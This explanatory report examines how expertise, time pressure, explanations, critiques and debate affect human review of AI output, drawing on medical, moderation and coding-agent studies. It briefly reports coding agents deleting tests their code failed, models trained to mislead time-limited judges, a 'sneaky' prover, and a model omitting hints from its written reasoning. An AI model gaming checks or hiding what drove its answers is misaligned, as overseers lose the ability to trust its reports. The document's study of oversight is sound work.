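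Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well AI moderates. Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest internal tests, its newer systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on content that broke its rules, and found 10% more violations. But employees said that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found wrongful removals harder to fix (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Guardian also reported that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

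Both accounts could be true. If AI makes far fewer mistakes on common English posts but more on rare slang in a smaller language, its average accuracy improves while speakers of that language get worse decisions. Those speakers then depend more on appeals, and on a reviewer who knows the language and has more than a few seconds to read the post.

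## What does expertise add, and can it replace time?

Expertise can sometimes replace time. A moderator who knows the local slang may need only seconds to judge a post that would still baffle a colleague after ten minutes. In other cases, expertise helps a reviewer find more flaws but doesn't speed up the search, so the expert still needs time.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

A reviewer can have domain expertise without system expertise, or the reverse. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell an AI agent exactly which rules a Python script must follow to reconcile the accounts, and who catches an unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong. But the accountant may not know that coding agents sometimes delete a test their code has failed. An engineer who works with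 agents every day would look for the missing test, but might not notice a refund in the wrong month.

A reviewer needs more than domain expertise to know when to overrule an AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is used by doctors who are right in 80%. If their mistakes are independent, then in 100 cases both are right in 72, only DocBot is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. A doctor who always trusts their own judgement is right in 80 cases, while DocBot alone is right in 90. To beat DocBot, the doctor has to overrule it in enough of the 8 cases without overruling it in too many of the 18. Knowing that DocBot often fails with patients who take several medicines, for example, would help, but doctors don't learn that in medical school.

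### Finding more or finding it faster

In the earlier search model for long and short reports, a reader's chance of finding a flaw rises towards a ceiling, and the search time sets how fast. Suppose a novice has a ceiling of 60% and a search time of 20 minutes. One expert understands more of the evidence, which raises the ceiling to 90%. Another knows where to look, which cuts the search time to 10 minutes.

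| Minutes available | Novice | Expert with a higher ceiling | Expert with a shorter search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 24% | 35% | 38% |
| 20 | 38% | 57% | 52% |
| 60 | 57% | 86% | 60% |

The expert who searches faster does in 10 minutes exactly what the novice does in 20, so this kind of expertise can replace time. The expert with the higher ceiling finds flaws that the novice would miss even with a whole day, but takes just as long to work through the material. Hurrying this expert is especially wasteful, because halving a 20-minute review lowers the expert's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for the novice.

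The US patent office gives examiners less time for each application when they are promoted, assuming, as employers often do, that experienced people search faster. Grants jump after each cut, which suggests that experience doesn't make up for all the lost time.

### Experts and novices given wrong advice

Experts are better than novices at resisting wrong advice, but they still follow a lot of it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

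Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the wrong advice both times. These figures imply that radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians in about 38%.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to judge an individual. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter of them would have got both wrong. Also, nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the radiologists may have done better simply because they read X-rays better.

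Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with disease in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Knowing about these blind spots is a kind of expertise that saves time, because a physician can check them first.

Later experiments distinguished more levels of experience. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there.

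In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either about right or far off. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

| Material | What the percentages measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
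|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings with right advice → with wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Brain scans | Scans rated clear without AI → with a false alarm | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Written breast cases | Correct decisions with a right estimate → with a wrong one | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |

The brain scans provide the clearest evidence that experience protects against bad advice, because the groups did equally well without AI and differed only when the AI raised a false alarm. But each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

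Experienced and inexperienced radiologists scored almost the same on the mammograms when the AI's advice was right. A hospital whose AI is usually right could therefore replace its senior readers with juniors and see little change in average accuracy. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, the seniors would be only three percentage points more accurate overall, based on the figures in the table, but they would correctly read more than twice as many of the mammograms the AI got wrong.

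Residents nearing the end of their training resisted bad advice better than very experienced radiologists did. One likely reason is that the residents' written cases already described the findings, so they could quickly compare the AI's estimate with the text, while the radiologists had to find the evidence in an image. If so, an expert's resistance depends on both experience and how easily the expert can check the advice.

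These experiments can't show how often experts miss errors at work. The AI was wrong much more often than a deployed tool usually is, and no patient's health was at stake. The frequent errors could have made participants more alert, while the lack of consequences could have made them careless. The experiments also didn't compare short reviews with long ones, so they don't show whether experts searched faster or understood more.

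### Specialists working with a language model

Specialists also accept wrong answers from language models, even after working out the right answer themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians. Only three were still residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

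Despite the improvement, the physicians did worse when CORA was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong on 92 of the 736 occasions. The physicians had the right answer on 48 of these before they saw CORA's, but on only 31 afterwards. In the other 17 cases they showed *over-reliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI output.

Physicians were more likely to give up a right answer in favor of CORA's wrong one when they thought its citations supported it. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that looked well supported may also have come from harder questions.

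CORA's answers were correct about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of them. Sánchez describes a similar gap in a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

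Sánchez suggests that physicians can't easily tell when to accept a diagnosis, because checking one takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. On a mammogram, by contrast, a radiologist can look at the spot the AI has flagged. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, expertise saves little time on open-ended problems, where the expert has to redo most of the work.

Evidence from ordinary practice also suggests that clinicians let harmful advice through. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found that the model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. But clinicians using the tool also fully removed a risk from their own first notes in 118 cases. The figures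 don't separate experienced clinicians from new ones.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code give it more freedom than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the next), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. These figures are from before auto mode became the default.

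Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also know better when to step in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical in its report on the data, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

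The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better oversight. Someone who refuses a bad command when the agent asks for permission has no need to interrupt it later. Interruptions should therefore increase when people stop approving each step, even if they are no more watchful. People also interrupt for reasons other than errors. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, experienced users interrupt to give context or corrections in about 3% of turns, and new users in just under 2%.

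More importantly, as with approval rates, nobody knows how many mistakes there were to catch. Users who complete 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start. The data clearly show greater trust, but they don't show whether oversight improved. Anthropic could find out by planting errors in both groups' sessions, as it did with its paid testers.

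Expertise in the task also increases the amount of work to check. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's apparent expertise from the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An instruction from a novice typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 240 words a minute, the novice could read the output in two and a half minutes and the expert in about 13, so the expert would have to read more than five times as fast to finish in the same time.

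Experts got better results. Novices succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came with a working knowledge of the subject, and deeper mastery added little.

These ratings are partly circular because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could make its user look more expert. A session rated successful may also contain a flaw that neither the user nor the tests detected.

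### How reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may lose skill if they rely on AI every day, though the evidence conflicts. The best-known study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths. According to Sánchez, the researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

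The doctors may have been short of time rather than skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced. Busier doctors may have hurried or been tired. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits.

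Others accept that skills shift but don't see this as necessarily harmful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise spotting growths less may give more attention to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

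A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The margin of error includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish study's central estimate.

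The studies may have reached different results because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the tool. That would be little help to an overseer who uses AI for most cases and must suddenly work without it for one.

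The Norwegian tool raised less experienced doctors' rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while it was on. Afterwards the rate was 36.3%, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they could no longer distinguish it from the starting level. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that the doctors learned from the tool, although some of them performed so few colonoscopies in the last phase that it could have missed a small improvement.

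An organisation can also lose expertise when its experts leave. Tate and Yang heard from organisations where senior reviewers, overloaded with AI-written drafts, were burning out and resigning. They warn that their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI content more and sign it off quickly. Meanwhile, companies are cutting or not filling the junior jobs where people used to learn to review. Tate and Yang's evidence doesn't show how common this pattern is.

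If it is common, managers could easily mistake it for progress, because junior reviewers who sign off quickly would clear the backlog. The mammogram results suggest average accuracy would hardly change as long as the AI was usually right.

### What training improves

The evidence is strongest for training in the subject. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, all the residents who resisted wrong estimates had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They were also in their fourth or fifth year, so the study can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of general experience.

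The evidence that training about AI helps is weaker. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered suggestions.

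After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered performance by about 28 points in each, even though physicians had more than 12 minutes per case. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a lot or not at all.

A general warning to be sceptical may not be enough. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting new users practise on cases chosen to show where a system succeeds and fails, which would teach system expertise more directly, though they regard how to design such training as an open question.

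Physicians did better with a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians in which the AI's recommendations again contained serious errors in three of six cases. To help find the errors, the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

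The trial can't show which of the two aids made the difference. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they make the same error as ChatGPT, a physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

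## Do explanations help a reviewer who is short of time?

An explanation helps a hurried reviewer when it makes an answer quicker to check than to work out from scratch. If it only makes the answer more convincing, the reviewer will probably accept more of what the AI proposes, including its mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 100 AI answers, ten of which are wrong. Working out an answer from scratch takes five minutes, so the reviewer gets through 12 and can expect to catch about one error. Suppose instead that each answer comes with a page reference, and that looking it up takes 30 seconds and exposes 70% of errors. The reviewer can then check all 100 in 50 minutes and catch seven. A fluent paragraph of reasons may also take 30 seconds to read, but if the wrong answers come with equally good paragraphs, it won't help the reviewer catch any. To help, an explanation has to make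 checking faster, and the check has to come out differently for right and wrong answers.

### Over-reliance as a choice

People often accept wrong AI answers even when an explanation is in front of them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is partly a choice about effort. Someone who receives an AI answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. In a simplified version of their account, where a check always reveals an error, checking is the best option if

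v < r and v < p × L

where v is the cost of checking, r is the cost of redoing the task, p is the chance that the AI is wrong and L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. Many explanations fail the first condition. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

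On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line took much less effort than searching the maze. Other participants received the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which was harder to check. They accepted wrong suggestions more often than people with the highlighted path, and about as often as people with no explanation.

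Making the errors more obvious reduced over-reliance further. In a small exploratory study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, accepting every suggestion costs an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one, so p × L is 50 times as large at the higher rate.

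The weakness of these studies is that the explanations always revealed the errors. A real AI system can support a wrong answer with reasons that look sound, so the reviewer may see no mistake in the explanation.

### Reasons a reviewer can check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations enable a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone only if they let the person verify the AI's answer.

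In one of their examples, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In another example, the AI judges that a film review is positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader who looks only at them will accept the wrong answer, and one who wants to be sure has to read the whole review. Both explanations highlight text, so the format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation is useful.

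Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The 24 include the pricing experiment in which a visible formula made some mistakes harder to catch, since the formula shows how the model reached a price but not whether the price is right.

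The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. The evidence would be stronger if someone had classified the explanations first and then predicted which would help.

An explanation can also let a reviewer verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a correct path to one gives the reviewer little information about the other two. Similarly, an AI agent can show that its change to a program fixes a bug without showing that the change creates no others.

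Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation of a single decision need not describe how the AI reached its answer. A quotation that proves Einstein's birthplace is just as good if the AI looked for it after answering. This works for an overseer who has to judge the answer, but not for one who has to judge whether the system is behaving honestly, because that overseer needs to check the process itself.

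### Judging against a timer

Time pressure can make people over-rely even on explanations that are easy to check. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it.

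Some participants saw the advice at the start, while others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. The second design comes from research on *cognitive forcing*, making people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance.

In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw one clock for the whole session and another that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. An inferior medicine earns half a mark in the accuracy figures, and over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

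| Form of help | Accuracy, without timers → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI advice at the start | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer, then AI advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| A random mix of the three | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When people were in a hurry, their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points without AI advice and by three points with it. But those who saw the advice at the start became much more likely to accept it when it was flawed.

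The better design depends on what happens to the cases nobody reaches. At the timed speeds, a person who sees the advice first finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, and one who answers first finishes about 22. If 40% of the recommendations are flawed, both people reject about five flawed ones, but the faster person accepts about seven and the slower person about four. If unreviewed recommendations wait for approval, answering first lets fewer flaws through. If they take effect anyway, that advantage disappears, because the flaws in the slower person's seven unread cases go through too.

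The intermediate symptom in each explanation helped people confirm that a medicine was suitable, but not that it was the best one, so they could check the explanation and still accept inferior advice. The experiment shows how people in a hurry use explained advice, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanations because every recommendation came with one.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, found no significant rise in over-reliance under time pressure. Those participants alternated between timed and untimed periods, and people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, giving them more time after a busy month may not immediately restore careful review.

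People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, having to answer first raised over-reliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but slowed the others down without a clear gain.

### Persuasive reasons in thirty seconds

A second study, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), compared two kinds of explanation on a task where 302 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People do little better than chance at this task, and neither kind of explanation lets them really check the answer. Highlighted words in a review, for example, can't prove that the writer stayed at the hotel.

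Each participant judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The third also saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which Haduong and Smith had told to justify whichever label the AI had chosen, right or wrong.

Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For another third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

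Without extra pressure, the ChatGPT explanations helped people adopt correct advice and stick to their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. This counts against the view that only checkable explanations are useful. Perhaps ChatGPT's arguments for wrong labels were often visibly weak, which would have given careful readers a clue that the advice was wrong.

The benefit disappeared under time pressure. People with ChatGPT explanations became significantly worse both at adopting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. On average, participants used only about 20 of the 30 seconds available. One wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." A visible countdown can evidently make people hurry more than they need to.

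The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra care is of little use to someone who can't tell a genuine review from a fake. The participants were lay people, and an experienced fraud investigator might have found more to check.

### When reviewers agree with a written rationale

A field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested the effect of written AI explanations on real decisions. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some also saw its reasons.

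An early account, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that evaluators with AI help, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave reasons on subjective criteria, but reasons made no significant difference on objective ones, such as whether an application was complete. Reasons are hardest to check on subjective criteria, since the AI can write a plausible case for a matter of opinion. The effects were similar for the 72 experts, although "expert" meant anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer.

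According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, people working alone made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time, while people in both AI groups did so about 75% of the time. That increase could be an improvement if the AI is usually right, so the researchers compared the decisions with those of four human experts.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone with people who received AI recommendations, either with or without reasons. According to its abstract, which is based on 3,002 decisions, both AI groups outperformed people working alone, and adding reasons made people follow the AI more often without improving their decisions further. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the journalist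 Heather Wright quotes the paper's latest version as finding that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow the AI when it rejected an entry, including entries that the experts wanted to keep.

Both versions report that the rationales didn't improve on a bare recommendation, and the later one also reports that they caused more of one kind of mistake. Neither shows that people who agreed with the AI were generally wrong. The experts' opinions are also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

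Mouse-tracking data in the early account hint at the cause. Evaluators who clicked more when the AI rejected an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule the AI's decision, particularly if they had seen the AI's reasons. Looking more closely may have exposed mistakes, or evaluators who already disagreed may have been looking for support.

Medical research has similar findings. In a Nature Medicine study, primary care doctors and lay people viewed images, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that adding explanations to the AI's advice did more harm than good in some situations.

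### Training models to write for hurried readers

Developers can also change how a model writes, so that its answers are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics. They had noticed that when a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

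Their remedy was a game between two models. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger "prover" earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played the helpful role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the game repeated.

Over several rounds of training, people working to a time limit got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only the small model had taken part in the training. They also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. Skill in writing for a hurried reader can therefore help or mislead that reader, depending in this case on whether the training rewarded correct answers. The researchers could reward correct answers because they knew the answers to the problems. They often wouldn't know the right answer when the task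 was a business strategy or a safety assessment.

In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a model rewarded for human approval instead. They trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards outputs people rate highly, then gave human judges three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training did not make the model better at its tasks, but it made the judges more likely to believe its answers. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

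A later post on the forum LessWrong re-examined the code and argued that bugs had made the rewards unusually easy to exploit. It did not find the effect after correcting one of the experiments. It is therefore uncertain how often ordinary training makes models more misleading, but the incentive exists wherever raters can't check the answers in the time they have.

### Critiques, debates and visible reasoning

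Developers can give the reviewer a second AI that looks for faults in an answer, instead of making the answer itself clearer. A specific criticism, such as "line 40 fails if the list is empty", gives a programmer one place to look and a claim to test quickly. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. People who used it to review ChatGPT's code outperformed those without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

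Critiques, too, can help a reviewer confirm flaws in code, but they can't show that the code is sound. When a critic points out no flaws, a hurried reviewer may be tempted to assume there are none.

Factual claims are a harder case because confirming them may require outside evidence. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking factual claims in AI outputs. This improved their accuracy, but they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and the relevant evidence, which they could check themselves.

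Evidence takes longer to read than an explanation. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that people checked claims faster with a language model's explanation than with a search engine, and about as accurately overall. But they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong.

In an experiment with 308 people, published by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2025, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the answers included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Including sources may therefore be a reasonable compromise, but it is not a complete safeguard, as the dermatologists who gave up correct diagnoses for well-cited wrong ones showed. Sources help only if the reader has time to check them and can tell whether they support the claim.

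Debate is meant to help judges who have less knowledge than the AI. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so judges could trust some of the evidence without reading the source.

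The quotations may have mattered as much as the arguments. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long text they hadn't read in full. The arguments didn't improve people's accuracy, but passages that a person had selected from the text did.

Debate can also help when judges have strong opinions. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, lay people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change up to 10 percentage points more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after talking to one AI adviser. They were still wrong about 30% of the time.

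None of these debate experiments compared short time budgets with long ones, and debates take time to read. If two sides each write three arguments of 150 words, the judge has to read 900 words, which takes nearly four minutes at 240 words a minute. That is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model but far too long for someone approving an agent's commands all day.

A model's own written reasoning is usually even longer, and may leave out what the overseer most needs to know. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked for cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A reader could check each step of the reasoning and correctly accept the answer without learning where it came from. An overseer who wants to know whether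 a model is cheating can't make up for such omissions by reading more of the reasoning.

### What still works in a short review

When a reviewer has less than a minute, the evidence best supports pointing them to something they can check at a glance, such as a path drawn on a maze, a sentence in a trusted source or a line of code with a specific fault. How much this helps depends on whether it addresses the reviewer's question. For example, proof that an agent's plan will work is of little use to a reviewer who needs to know whether the plan is safe.

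Written rationales have the weakest record. They take time to read, they led evaluators to follow bad rejections, and their one clear benefit in the hotel experiment disappeared when a timer was added. Showing the evidence on the first screen instead would save time and probably reduce over-reliance. A reviewer with more time could still open the rationale to find claims worth testing.

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can also work under time pressure, but in the timed experiment it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than showing the advice first, an increase of a third. A radiologist with ten minutes for a scan has time for that, but a content moderator with 15 seconds a post would need almost twice as long.

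## Which cases should get the reviewer's time?

An organisation that can't review every case carefully has to decide which ones to check lightly or not at all. Under *uniform review*, every case gets the same few minutes. Under *random sampling*, reviewers check some cases picked by chance and leave the rest unread. Under *risk-based routing*, a person or a program first estimates which cases are most likely to contain a serious flaw, and reviewers spend most of their time on those.

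*From Months to Days* describes a problem that the United Nations University (UNU) says it faced, in which 500 papers arrive at a research centre with about a dozen qualified reviewers. At five to six hours a paper, each reviewer would need roughly 230 hours. Instead, UNU's AI system scores every paper. Papers that score clearly above or below the threshold get a quick decision, and experts concentrate on the borderline ones. UNU also advises rechecking a sample of the AI's outputs from time to time, because a confident score can be wrong.

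### Where the next minute does the most good

The basic rule of risk-based routing is to spend the next minute wherever it should prevent the most harm. In the search model from earlier sections, a reviewer who has already spent t minutes on a case can expect the next minute to prevent roughly

p × H × (q/τ) × e^(−t/τ)

where p is the chance that the case has a flaw, H is the harm the flaw would do if it got through, q is the ceiling on detection and τ is the search time. The last factor shrinks as the review goes on. A reviewer should therefore start with the riskiest case, but move on once another case offers more for the next minute.

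Suppose a reviewer has 600 minutes for 100 cases, q is 0.9, τ is 10 minutes and every flaw is equally harmful. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case finds 41% of the flaws. If a filter flags 20 cases that together contain 80% of the flaws, the reviewer can find 68% of all flaws in the same 600 minutes by spending 24 minutes on each flagged case and 1.5 minutes on each of the others.

The gain depends entirely on how well the filter picks out flawed cases. If the filter is uninformative, the 20 flagged cases contain only 20% of the flaws, and a reviewer who splits their time the same way finds 26% of all flaws, which is much worse than treating every case alike. The split beats uniform review only if the flagged cases contain more than about 40% of the flaws.

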